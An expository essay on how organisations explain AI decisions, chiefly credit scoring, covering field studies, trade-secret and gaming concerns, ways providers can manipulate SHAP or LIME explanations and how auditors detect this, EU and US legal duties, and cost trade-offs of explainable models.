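The developer who relabelled the SHAP plots had worked on the model and could look up how each input behaved, but the Dutch police gave a similar task to people without that access. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of how the police introduced a learning algorithm that predicted where and when crimes such as burglary would occur. Intelligence officers, back-office staff who until then had mainly searched databases for their colleagues, had to explain its predictions to police managers. They received a map with coloured squares but no reasons for the predictions.

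At first the officers acted as messengers. For each weekly report they made 168 selections in a menu, one for every time slot and type of crime, and typed the results into a list. The managers found the lists too long and unfocused to be very useful.

The officers then tried to act as interpreters, and asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why a square had turned red. The data scientists answered that the algorithm could not easily display this, and sent a list of its variables, which did not show which ones lay behind a particular prediction. One officer explained that the police could send patrols if a prediction came from past crimes in the area, but should advise people to fit better locks if it came from the residents' wealth.

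The officers searched police records for likely reasons instead. They cut the report from an average of 28 time slots to five and from 56 locations to two, and added details such as outdated locks or suspects who had been active nearby. Managers liked the new reports and invited the officers to their meetings. But the officers did not know whether the algorithm had used any of these details, so their explanations may have been sensible accounts of burglary without being faithful to the model.

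The officers eventually became curators. They had a simple spreadsheet tool built to analyse past crimes, drew their own conclusions, and used the algorithm at most to confirm them. The managers never noticed the change. They had given the algorithm much of the credit when burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, although the fall could have had other causes.

Customer advisers at a bank may give convincing but wrong explanations for refusals if they cannot query the model or talk to the people who built it. For example, an adviser might write a letter blaming an overdraft in the applicant's file, even though the overdraft made no difference to the score. A validator could catch this error by removing the overdraft from the application and running the model again.

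Sometimes the expert who makes the decision also has to interpret the AI's output. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer and to determine children's bone age. In all three departments, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without an explanation, which left the radiologist less certain.

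Only the lung cancer specialists regularly worked the AI's results into their diagnoses. They examined each result and related it to their own knowledge, which took a lot of effort when they were already overstretched. Radiologists in the other two departments either routinely ignored the AI or accepted its results without much reflection. Both habits save time, but neither is appropriate reliance on the AI. The hospital had a human expert checking the AI in every department, but the checks added little in these two.

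One response is to give AI and radiologists clearly separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) reports that the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar support this approach. Radiologists might then have to reconcile two opinions in fewer cases, but the hospital would still have to justify how it divided the cases.

### How much effort organisations put in

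Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes explanation as teamwork for which managers have to set aside time. One of the chapter's two industrial cases is a pump manufacturer that uses AI to spot unusual sensor readings from its customers' pumps. Data analysts work out which readings triggered an alert, and service technicians judge whether they point to a fault or to a rare but harmless state. If the team understands the cause, it adds a rule to the company's older, rule-based software. Staff can read and adjust the rule, and the software can display it when it triggers an alarm.

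Herrmann distinguishes four levels of organisational effort across eight areas of work. Two of those areas bear directly on explanation.

| Effort | Explanations | Improving the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or low | Hardly necessary once the AI is in use | The supplier provides new versions |
| Medium | Individual professionals consult them in exceptional cases | Users pass on their experience to internal specialists |
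| High | Teams work them out together, for themselves or for customers | Professionals and small teams make adjustments in-house |
| Very high | The whole organisation uses them to justify decisions, also to partners | The whole company improves the AI continuously |

If a bank's loan officers look at a SHAP chart only when a score surprises them, the bank is at the medium level. It would reach the high level if officers and data scientists met regularly to review disputed refusals. The low level is reasonable for a tool that sorts incoming post, but hard to defend for a credit model, because applicants keep asking for reasons long after its launch.

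Herrmann acknowledges that the levels do not come from data, so they are not evidence that more effort produces better explanations. A weekly meeting about misleading SHAP values, for example, may only spread the misunderstanding. Herrmann also expects the higher levels to meet resistance because they involve more people with diverging interests.

### Why organisations withhold explanations

An organisation with enough money, time and skill may still choose to explain very little, partly because it fears complaints. A product manager told Kareem and colleagues that newsrooms saw no point in provoking readers who were not unhappy with their recommendations. Other reasons are easier to defend in public, and how good they are depends on what the organisation withholds.

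A trade secret has commercial value because competitors do not know it. A bank may have spent years finding out which inputs predict default, and an applicant who receives an explanation is free to pass it on. But some explanations reveal much more than others. A rival lender would learn nothing new from a letter that cites two missed payments, whereas it could copy the model from a full list of its inputs and weights. The argument for secrecy is therefore much stronger for the full list, and in the EU a regulator or court may have to weigh that argument against the applicant's right to an explanation.

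Disclosing a rule can also make it stop working, because people can game it. Suppose 1,000 applicants say they want a loan for home improvements and 1,000 say they want one for a holiday. In the first group 4% default, and in the second 10% do, so the bank gives extra points for home improvements. It then publishes the rule, and half of the holiday group write "home improvements" on the form. The home-improvement group now has 1,500 people and 40 + 50 = 90 defaults, a rate of 6%. When the bank refits its model, applicants who really want the loan for home improvements get fewer points than before.

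Employees can game a system too. In Herrmann's other case, managers planned to let only a few key users adjust software that predicts when machines need maintenance. They worried that workers would change the warning thresholds to give themselves fewer repairs. The workers' side objected that key users would know too little about the individual machines to adjust the software well.

Explanations can also help someone copy a model. Take the simplest case, a score that is a plain weighted sum of twelve inputs:

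score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂.

A rival who sees only scores must find 13 unknown numbers, the 12 weights and b, and needs the scores of 13 suitably different applications to do so. If the bank also reports how steeply the score changes with each input, one application is enough, because the 12 slopes are the weights and subtracting the weighted inputs from the score leaves b.

Boosted trees are harder to copy from their explanations, because their gradients are zero almost everywhere and their attributions change from one applicant to the next. Still, each explanation gives a rival a dozen numbers in addition to the score, and a counterfactual shows a point just across the boundary between refusal and approval. With enough explanations, the rival can train a close imitation. Language model providers have a similar reason to hide full chains of thought, since a competitor could train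 its own model on them.

This argument supports limiting the numerical explanations given to anonymous users, but it hardly justifies refusing one applicant a sentence about missed payments, because a rival would need a great many such sentences to reconstruct anything. A bank can limit how many explanations each person may request, round the numbers, or report only the main reasons, although rounding and omission also make the explanation less useful to honest applicants.

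Privacy is another reason to limit explanations. Bhatt and colleagues mention the risk of model inversion, in which someone works backwards from a model's outputs to personal information about the people in its training data. Detailed explanations give the attacker more information to use. Because this risk also falls on past borrowers, the bank cannot simply choose to accept it.

### How a provider can manipulate an explanation

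An organisation that controls both the model and the explanation can mislead people without changing any decisions. An engineer at one of the news organisations was sceptical about explanations for readers for this reason, saying they "can be manipulated a lot".

The simplest way to shape an explanation is to choose a convenient baseline. Suppose a credit model adds up separate effects, and an applicant's postcode and debt both lower the score. The provider can compare the applicant with everyone or only with people from the same postcode. If average debt is the same in both groups, the second comparison leaves out the postcode's effect but shows the same effect for debt.

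| Compared with | Average score of that group | Effect of debt | Effect of postcode | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.50 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.30 |
| Applicants from the same postcode | 0.42 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.30 |

Both rows are correct SHAP calculations for the same model and the same person. In the second row, the postcode has no effect because everyone in the comparison group shares it, and the lower starting score already includes the penalty. An applicant who sees only the two effects would conclude that the model ignores postcodes. A validator who knows that the baseline matters can catch this by asking for it.

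Another method takes advantage of the unrealistic applications on which LIME and SHAP run the model. A provider can build a system that tells them apart from real ones:

score(x) = score from the hidden model, if x looks like a real application

score(x) = score from the harmless model, if x looks artificial.

The hidden model might penalise certain postcodes, while the harmless one considers only debt. Real applicants get the hidden model's decisions. But if the system recognises most of LIME's altered copies as artificial, LIME's weights will mainly describe the harmless model, and debt will appear as the reason for the decision. Volkswagen did something similar with software that recognised emissions tests and cut its diesel cars' pollution only during those tests.

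An applicant can hardly detect any of this without knowing how the model treated other people, because a single refusal is almost always consistent with the reason given for it. If the stated reason is debts above 40% of income, the applicant would have to find someone with a higher debt-to-income ratio whom the bank approved, and even then the bank could point to some other difference between them.

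An auditor has a better chance of detecting false reasons but needs access to the model and a large sample of refusals. If the provider gives false reasons in 1% of refusals, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one. A 95% chance requires a sample of 299. To recognise a false reason, the auditor has to run the model on realistic pairs of applications that differ only in the suspected input. A dishonest provider could supply a model altered to pass the audit. To guard against this, the auditor can rerun past applications and check whether the model reproduces the original decisions.

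These examples show that manipulation is possible, but not that it is common. A provider can also produce the first table by accident if it leaves the baseline on a default setting.

### When the model belongs to someone else

A bank that buys its model still has to answer the applicant, but the provider keeps much of the evidence the bank needs to do so, with the amount depending on the contract. The table shows how this evidence is typically divided when the provider runs the model on its own computers.

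| Question for the bank | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts counted against this applicant? | Scores for altered versions of the application | The bank, if the contract allows enough runs |
| Did the model learn from faulty records? | The training data | The provider |
| Why would the same application have passed last month? | The earlier version and a log of changes | The provider |
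| What comparison lies behind the SHAP chart? | The baseline and the software's settings | The provider, unless it documents them |

The bank can answer only the first of the four questions by experiment, as a validator can by editing a language model's prompts. If the loan officer asks the validator, and the validator asks the provider, the applicant may receive an explanation that nobody at the bank could check.

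One of Kareem's interviewees worked with a ready-made recommender from an outside company. The team and its editors had added their own rules for filtering and reordering articles. A team like this can explain its own rules in detail, but it depends on what the supplier discloses to explain the underlying ranking. Herrmann's lowest level of effort, where an organisation leaves all improvement to the supplier, has the same weakness. It may save work, but staff learn little about the system they are supposed to explain.

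Providers have little reason to prepare evidence that nobody requests. An executive at an AI vendor told Evite and colleagues that regulators in a less mature market hardly ever asked how the company's model worked. A large bank can make such evidence a condition of purchase, but a small one may have to accept the provider's standard contract. If many banks rely on the same few providers, a misleading explanation tool can produce the same error at all of these banks, and perhaps none will have the data to notice it.

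A company can show sensitive evidence to an outside evaluator and publish only part of it. For example, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. The AI company Anthropic let METR see evidence that it redacted from the public version.

Readers of such an assessment can see the conclusion but not all the evidence for it, so they must rely on the evaluator's competence and independence. A bank's supervisor could examine a provider's training data and baselines on similar terms, and tell the public only whether they were sound. This would protect the provider's secrets and make a hidden postcode penalty harder to maintain. The bank would still have to write to refused applicants to tell them which facts had counted in their case.

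## What the law requires organisations to explain

European Union law partly determines what a bank must tell an applicant who is refused credit. Three overlapping laws give the applicant a right to an explanation: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the new Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. They differ in what triggers the right and who must provide the explanation.

| Law | Trigger | Who must explain | What the explanation must contain | Start date |
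|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision made solely by automated means, with legal or similarly significant effects | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which can be a credit bureau | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check on a consumer that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit check, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | 20 November 2026, through national laws |
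| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision that relies on a listed high-risk system, has legal or similar effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on a literal reading |

### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions. Credit bureaus could therefore argue that they only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

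The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, rejected this argument on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how scoring works, but kept the weights secret. The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise the duty to explain would have fallen on the bank, which didn't know how the score was calculated, rather than on SCHUFA, which did.

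The judgment does not specify how often a loan officer must depart from the score for the decision to count as human. A bank whose officers reject almost everyone with a low score will find it hard to argue that they decide independently.

Authorities have also enforced the right against banks directly. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 over a credit card application that its software had rejected. The customer, who had a good SCHUFA score and a high income, asked why. The bank gave only general information about its scoring and would not explain why it had rejected this application.

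### What the explanation has to contain

In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court set out what "meaningful information" means. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked for the logic behind the result, and years of litigation followed over whether Dun & Bradstreet had provided it.

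The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty. A bank whose model has 500 boosted trees therefore can't comply by sending the customer all of them. The duty applies however the model works, so the bank also can't refuse to explain the result because the model is too complex.

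The Court also suggested that an explanation might be transparent enough if the company told the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement as well as a technical one. A plain, sensible reason that had no influence on the score would not meet this requirement. The wording also casts doubt on some earlier national rulings. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes an Amsterdam appeal court that required a company to disclose only the weights it used across all cases, and an Austrian court that took a similar view. General weights may mislead an individual, because income could carry half the weight in the model overall while a missed payment decided that person's application.

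A company can no longer decide on its own to refuse an explanation because of trade secrets. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. A bank might still keep its exact weights secret. Górski reports that national courts have let companies withhold source code and exact parameters, and have not required them to disclose enough for applicants to recalculate their own scores.

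### The lender's new duty

The GDPR right to an explanation may not apply if a loan officer reads the whole file and can overrule the score. The Consumer Credit Directive closes most of this gap because its right applies whenever the credit check involves automated processing. The lender must provide an explanation even if a bureau supplied the score. Applicants can also give their view and ask the lender to review both the credit check and the decision.

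The directive required member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026, so lenders have little experience with it yet. It does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000.

The directive's wording is also vague. Górski notes that explaining the "logic" could mean anything from stating that the bank used AI to providing the full set of formulas. The wording closely resembles the GDPR's, which Górski treats as a guide to interpreting the directive. If courts agree, the 2025 judgment will rule out both extremes. A bank that relies on a bureau's score will then need a contract that gives it enough information to explain its decision.

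The directive also limits the information a lender may use in the check. That information must be relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate, and it must concern the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An EU bank that scored consumers on how often they log in to its app, as one bank did in an Asian market, would have to justify using that input as well as explain it.

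### Whether the AI Act's right already applies

Article 86 of the AI Act requires the deployer, here the bank, to provide "clear and meaningful explanations". The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Act's list of high-risk systems, in Annex III, includes models that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Customers therefore cannot use Article 86 when a fraud model blocks their card payment.

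The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent one. The research programme AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only where the GDPR provides no explanation. Górski goes further and considers it inapplicable to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers the subject. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans, but Article 86 could still help a job applicant, or someone refused a mortgage by a human officer who had consulted a score, since the directive covers neither case.

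Article 86's start date is harder to establish, but it should be the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, which include credit scoring, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows. The Austrian Sozialministerium's manual *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) also gave 2 August 2026, before the postponement.

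A bank could make two arguments against this reading. First, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act, so arguably no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. Second, under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operator only if the design later changes significantly. A bank that launched a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86. The amended text does not settle either point. For now, a refused borrower has a stronger case under the GDPR or national consumer credit law.

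### What supervisors can demand

The rights above concern one person's decision, whereas supervisors examine the whole model.

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require the provider of a credit model to document the model's design, logic and performance, and to give deployers instructions for interpreting its output and overseeing it. Market surveillance authorities will be able to obtain source code in some circumstances. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law now request a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can demand it from the provider or the bank.

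Banks have little official help in preparing. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management. The Omnibus also weakened organisations' duty to ensure that staff have enough AI literacy, which affects how well staff can read explanations. Organisations now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

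Banking supervisors were examining models long before the AI Act. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued influential guidance on model risk that asked banks to document their models, have independent people challenge them, check that the underlying theory was sound, and compare predictions with outcomes. Validators can do much of this without being able to explain why a model turned down a particular loan applicant. For example, they can check a model's accuracy by comparing predicted with actual defaults.

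Canada's banking and insurance supervisor published a new version of its model-risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025. Under the guideline, which explicitly covers AI, institutions should match their controls to the risk each model poses. It takes effect on 1 May 2027.

These approaches work less well when nobody can follow the model. In *Managing Explanations*, a 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements that offers regulators non-binding advice, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues note that existing explanation methods have serious limitations. They suggest that supervisors could accept a hard-to-explain model if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest tighter limits, such as allowing complex AI only for certain types of exposure or setting a minimum for the resulting capital requirement.

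### Do European supervisors forbid black boxes?

The law does not generally ban machine-learning models in finance, although some of the finance professionals whom Evite and colleagues interviewed believed it did. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, which means that it permits such systems under conditions. The European Central Bank does not ban banks from using machine-learning models to calculate capital either, since its guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, includes expectations for them.

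The closest thing to a ban on opaque systems is a 2022 Court of Justice ruling on the screening of air passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime (case C-817/19). The court held that authorities may not use self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human review, partly because people could not effectively challenge a match if nobody could tell why the program had produced it. The ruling interpreted a law that requires authorities to set their criteria in advance, and no such requirement applies to a bank's credit model.

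The belief is still a reasonable rule of thumb when a bank rejects consumers automatically and cannot work out which facts led to a rejection, because the bank then cannot give the explanation that the 2025 judgment requires. But a bank may use boosted trees that nobody can follow if it can run enough tests on them to identify those facts.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, they must tell applicants either the specific principal reasons or that they have a right to request them. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, even when it is true.

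The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose its reasons for refusing credit. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons, as this invented scorecard shows.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
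|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 35 (gap 15) | 50 (gap 30) |
| Time in current job | 10 | 30 (gap 20) | 32 (gap 22) |
| Age of oldest credit card | 14 | 20 (gap 6) | 45 (gap 31) |

If the applicant is compared with people who just passed, the main reason for failing is their short time in the job, and the age of their credit card comes last. The card's age becomes the main reason if they are compared with everyone. Both answers are legally acceptable, so the result of this decades-old rule for plain scorecards depends on the comparison group, much as SHAP's results depend on its baseline. The first comparison is more useful to someone who wants to pass next time, because it shows how they differ from people who narrowly succeeded.

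The commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. An American letter can therefore give much less detail than European law now requires. For example, it could cite "length of employment" without stating how long would have been enough.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, said in a circular that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. A circular is only guidance, and the agency can withdraw it, as it did with dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons is in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so only Congress can remove it.

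### How explanation methods score against the AI Act

A bank still has to produce these explanations. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) makes the most systematic case that existing methods can help. The paper rates ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, identifies which properties each part of the AI Act requires, and combines the ratings with those requirements.

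For Article 86 they count faithfulness, robustness (whether explanations stay the same under small changes and resist manipulation) and brevity equally. Within each, a property that the law fully requires has a weight of 1 and one that it partly requires has a weight of 0.5. The rule-based method Anchors, for example, gets 1 out of 5 for stability, which they treat as mandatory, and 3 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, which they treat as partly required. Its robustness score is

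(1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.33.

The table applies their formula to four methods. DiCE is a program that generates counterfactual explanations.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first, at 0.76, for the technical documentation that providers must prepare. Methods that explain only single decisions, including LIME and DiCE, are unsuitable here because the documentation has to describe the whole model. Sovrano and colleagues recommend gathering the evidence with SHAP or a related method, then presenting it more simply, for example as rules or counterfactuals, to people who need something shorter. They also note that the law requires a reasonable level of clarity but not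 an explanation tailored to each recipient. This makes the task more manageable for a bank with thousands of applicants.

The ranking depends heavily on expert judgement. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT draft the ratings, then changed every one after reviewing the literature. They found that using different legal weights did not change the ranking, but they did not vary the ratings themselves. SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness is generous, given the proofs that its values can be consistent with almost any behaviour by a complex model. Sovrano and colleagues state that a high score does not prove compliance.

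On one reading of Article 86, the explanation given to an affected person need not be complete. That is defensible if the aim is to understand the main elements of a decision, but someone who wants to challenge the decision may need a factor that a short explanation leaves out.

### Explaining a decision or justifying it

Górski argues that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give applicants, because knowing how a model reached a result is different from knowing why the result is acceptable. People expect a judge to give the facts, the applicable rules and an argument that connects them, not to describe the firing of neurons or the passing moods behind the ruling. A judge who relies on an expert's report still has to give more than the expert's conclusion. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

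Suppose a bank's model refuses someone whose loan repayments would take up 41% of their income. A SHAP chart might show −0.12 for debt. To justify the refusal in Górski's sense, the bank would state the income and repayments on file, cite its limit of 35%, explain that the limit protects borrowers from loans they can't afford, and tell the applicant how to object. Most applicants could do more with this justification than with the chart. Górski also cites earlier research in which lawyers did not know how to interpret text that explanation software had highlighted.

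Someone can write a good justification without knowing what the model did. The Dutch police's intelligence officers gave managers convincing reasons for burglary predictions, but those reasons may have had nothing to do with the algorithm. In the American case *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a court accepted that the workings of COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, remained secret, partly because the sentence had a separate rationale. The defendant could read that rationale but could not check the score.

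The 2025 judgment on Dun & Bradstreet, which Górski does not discuss, supports half of the argument. The Court agreed that formulas are no use to applicants but still required an account of what the company actually did with their data. In the example above, the justification is sound if the bank refuses everyone above the 35% limit, whatever the model calculates. If the bank often lends to people above the limit and the model actually marked the applicant down for a new job, the letter is a rationalisation. The bank can check this by rerunning the application with lower repayments before it sends the letter.

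### Recourse and contesting need different facts

The Court suggested counterfactuals, which are also easy to produce and understand. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, accept these advantages but doubt that the usual counterfactuals help people challenge a decision. Recourse is about getting a different decision in future, and it assumes that the original decision was sound and the bank's advice is honest. Someone contesting a decision suspects that it was a mistake, which the bank may prefer not to reveal. Huang and Grote set a modest standard for helping such a person, which is that the information has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review.

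Advice on recourse is useful only if it concerns something the applicant can change, such as debt, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns something they can't change, such as ethnicity, sex or age. A program that searches for the smallest practical change will therefore tend to leave out the counterfactuals that would support a complaint.

Checking for discrimination can also require many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant who would still have been rejected as a white person or as a man, but would have got an interview as a white man. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this. With n characteristics that each have one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test: 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. If the company chooses which counterfactuals to disclose, it can pick harmless ones.

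Even the right counterfactual may be only a first step in challenging a decision. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, challenged rejections that relied on personality tests. He could not have succeeded just by showing that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to connect the result to his illness and show that the illness was irrelevant to the work. Credit applicants face a similar problem if a model uses postcodes but not ethnicity. A counterfactual can show that another postcode would have led to approval, but the applicant still needs evidence that the postcode stands in for ethnicity.

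Counterfactuals also give little help to an applicant whose debts the bank has recorded wrongly. A copy of the applicant's data would be more useful than any explanation of the bank's model, because it would show the mistake. The GDPR gives applicants the right to obtain that copy and to have errors corrected.

Huang and Grote propose letting people run a limited number of their own "what if" queries on the model. An applicant who suspected that a recent move had counted against them could test that without relying on the bank to mention it. The bank would have to set the limit low enough to make copying or gaming the model difficult. Ten queries would not be enough to search all 1,023 combinations, but an applicant could use them to test the few they suspected.

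## How organisations can match models and explanations to users

The law requires a bank to answer a refused applicant, but the bank still has to choose its model and decide how much to explain to everyone else. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) proposes three steps for making these choices. The organisation first describes the context in which people will use the system. It then looks at what the technical tools can deliver, from post-hoc methods to models that people can read directly. Finally, it decides how much to explain about the model as a whole and about single decisions, weighing the benefits against the costs.

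They divide the context into four factors. Audience covers who receives the explanation, what they know and how much time they have. Impact is the harm the system could do. Regulation covers the laws and fundamental rights involved, and operations covers whether the system needs explanations to work well, pass a safety check or win its users' trust. A credit model needs a lot of explanation on all four counts. A tool that sorts the bank's incoming post needs very little, because the worst it can do is misdirect a letter, and whoever opens the letter can notice the error.

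Beaudouin and colleagues list seven drawbacks of explaining decisions: the work of designing explanations, lower accuracy, the need to store records of decisions, exposure of trade secrets, interference with other aims such as fraud detection, less freedom in later decisions, and slower innovation. The loss of freedom is easy to overlook. If a bank tells one applicant that it refused them because their debts exceeded 40% of their income, the next applicant, with debts of 38%, can reasonably expect that debt won't be a problem. The bank may see this as a drawback, but applicants benefit from being able to hold the bank to the reasons it gives.

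Many of these costs are hard to quantify, so Beaudouin and colleagues suggest rating them low, medium or high, which leaves a lot to the rater's judgement. They also want to maximise the benefit to society, whereas a bank doing the analysis will mostly consider its own finances. Because the applicant bears most of the harm of a wrong refusal, Beaudouin and colleagues think regulation is needed.

The technical specification TS 6254, published in September 2025, offers more detailed international guidance (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers more roles, including system integrators, data providers and auditors, and addresses explanations from a system's inception to its retirement. It also covers evaluating the part of the system that produces explanations. For a bank, this means reconsidering the explanation method when it replaces a model, because a method that suited the old model may not suit the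 new one.

### A lending decision with a narrow margin

The following example is invented and only illustrates the arithmetic. A bank makes 20,000 loans a year using a scorecard, and 4.0% of them default. A boosted model would cut this to 3.8%, or 40 fewer defaults. Each default costs €6,000, so the bank would save €240,000. But the boosted model would add €150,000 a year in validation costs, and staff would spend an extra 30 minutes, at €60 an hour, on each of 2,000 requests for an explanation. The net gain is

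240,000 − 150,000 − (2,000 × 0.5 × 60) = €30,000.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Original value | New value | New net gain | No gain at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate with the boosted model | 3.8% | 3.85% | −€30,000 | 3.825% |
| Cost of a default | €6,000 | €5,000 | −€10,000 | €5,250 |
| Extra validation | €150,000 | €200,000 | −€20,000 | €180,000 |
| Explanation requests | 2,000 | 4,000 | −€30,000 | 3,000 |
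| Extra time per request | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | €50,000 | 45 minutes |

The default rate matters most and is hard to measure precisely. Even if nothing changed and borrowers defaulted independently, the number of defaults would typically differ by about 39 from one year to the next. Comparing one year before the change with one year after it therefore couldn't show whether the new model had prevented 40 defaults. Testing both models on the same past loans would give a more precise answer, though only for the kind of people the bank used to accept.

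The calculation also leaves out anything that doesn't appear in the bank's loan accounts: the harm to people whom the model wrongly refuses, the interest they would have paid, the benefit of explanations that expose faults in the data, and legal risk. A single fine of €300,000, like the one in Berlin, would wipe out ten years of gains. And the bank can't save the €60,000 by declining to answer, because the law requires an answer.

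The bank could also use an interpretable model, which on many tabular datasets is nearly as accurate as a boosted one. Suppose an additive model prevented 30 defaults, worth €180,000, instead of 40. If it cost an extra €75,000 to validate and each request took 15 minutes, the bank would gain €75,000 after these costs, more than twice as much as with the more accurate model.

### One record, several explanations

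How much detail an explanation needs depends on what its user has to do. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly automated car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist. An engineer investigating a crash afterwards needs a detailed account of how the car reached its decision, which would overwhelm the driver.

A bank can meet these different needs by explaining a decision in layers, as long as every layer draws on the same record of that decision. If each layer came from a different explanation method, the applicant could read that debt was the problem and then hear from the loan officer that the new job was the problem.

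Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 23%, above the bank's limit of 20%. The applicant's debts are 45% of income, and they have been in their current job for six months. The bank runs the model again with debts at 38% of income, and the risk falls to 19%. With the original debts but two years in the job, the risk is 21%. The bank records the inputs and all these results, and uses the record to produce three layers of explanation.

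| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Applicant | A short reason: debts of 45% of income led to the refusal, and at 38%, with everything else unchanged, the bank would have approved the loan |
| Loan officer | Factors to check: the debt figure and the documents behind it, the start date of the job, the result of each rerun, and a warning if the model has seen few similar applicants |
| Validator | Full documentation: the exact inputs, the model version, the limit, the settings of the explanation software, every rerun, and tests of the model across all applicants |

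The officer should also add to the record. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a loan officer who used to review credit scores, income and employment in a fixed order. When the bank introduces an AI recommendation, it has to add a step in which the officer compares the AI's reasons with the usual criteria and decides whether to follow, modify or override the recommendation. The officer also notes how the explanation affected the decision. A validator can later use these notes to check whether officers ever disagree with the model.

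Drawing on one record stops the three layers from contradicting each other, but a mistake in that record, such as a mistyped debt, will appear in all of them. The officer has the best chance of catching it, provided the officer's layer links to the original documents and not just to the number the model received.

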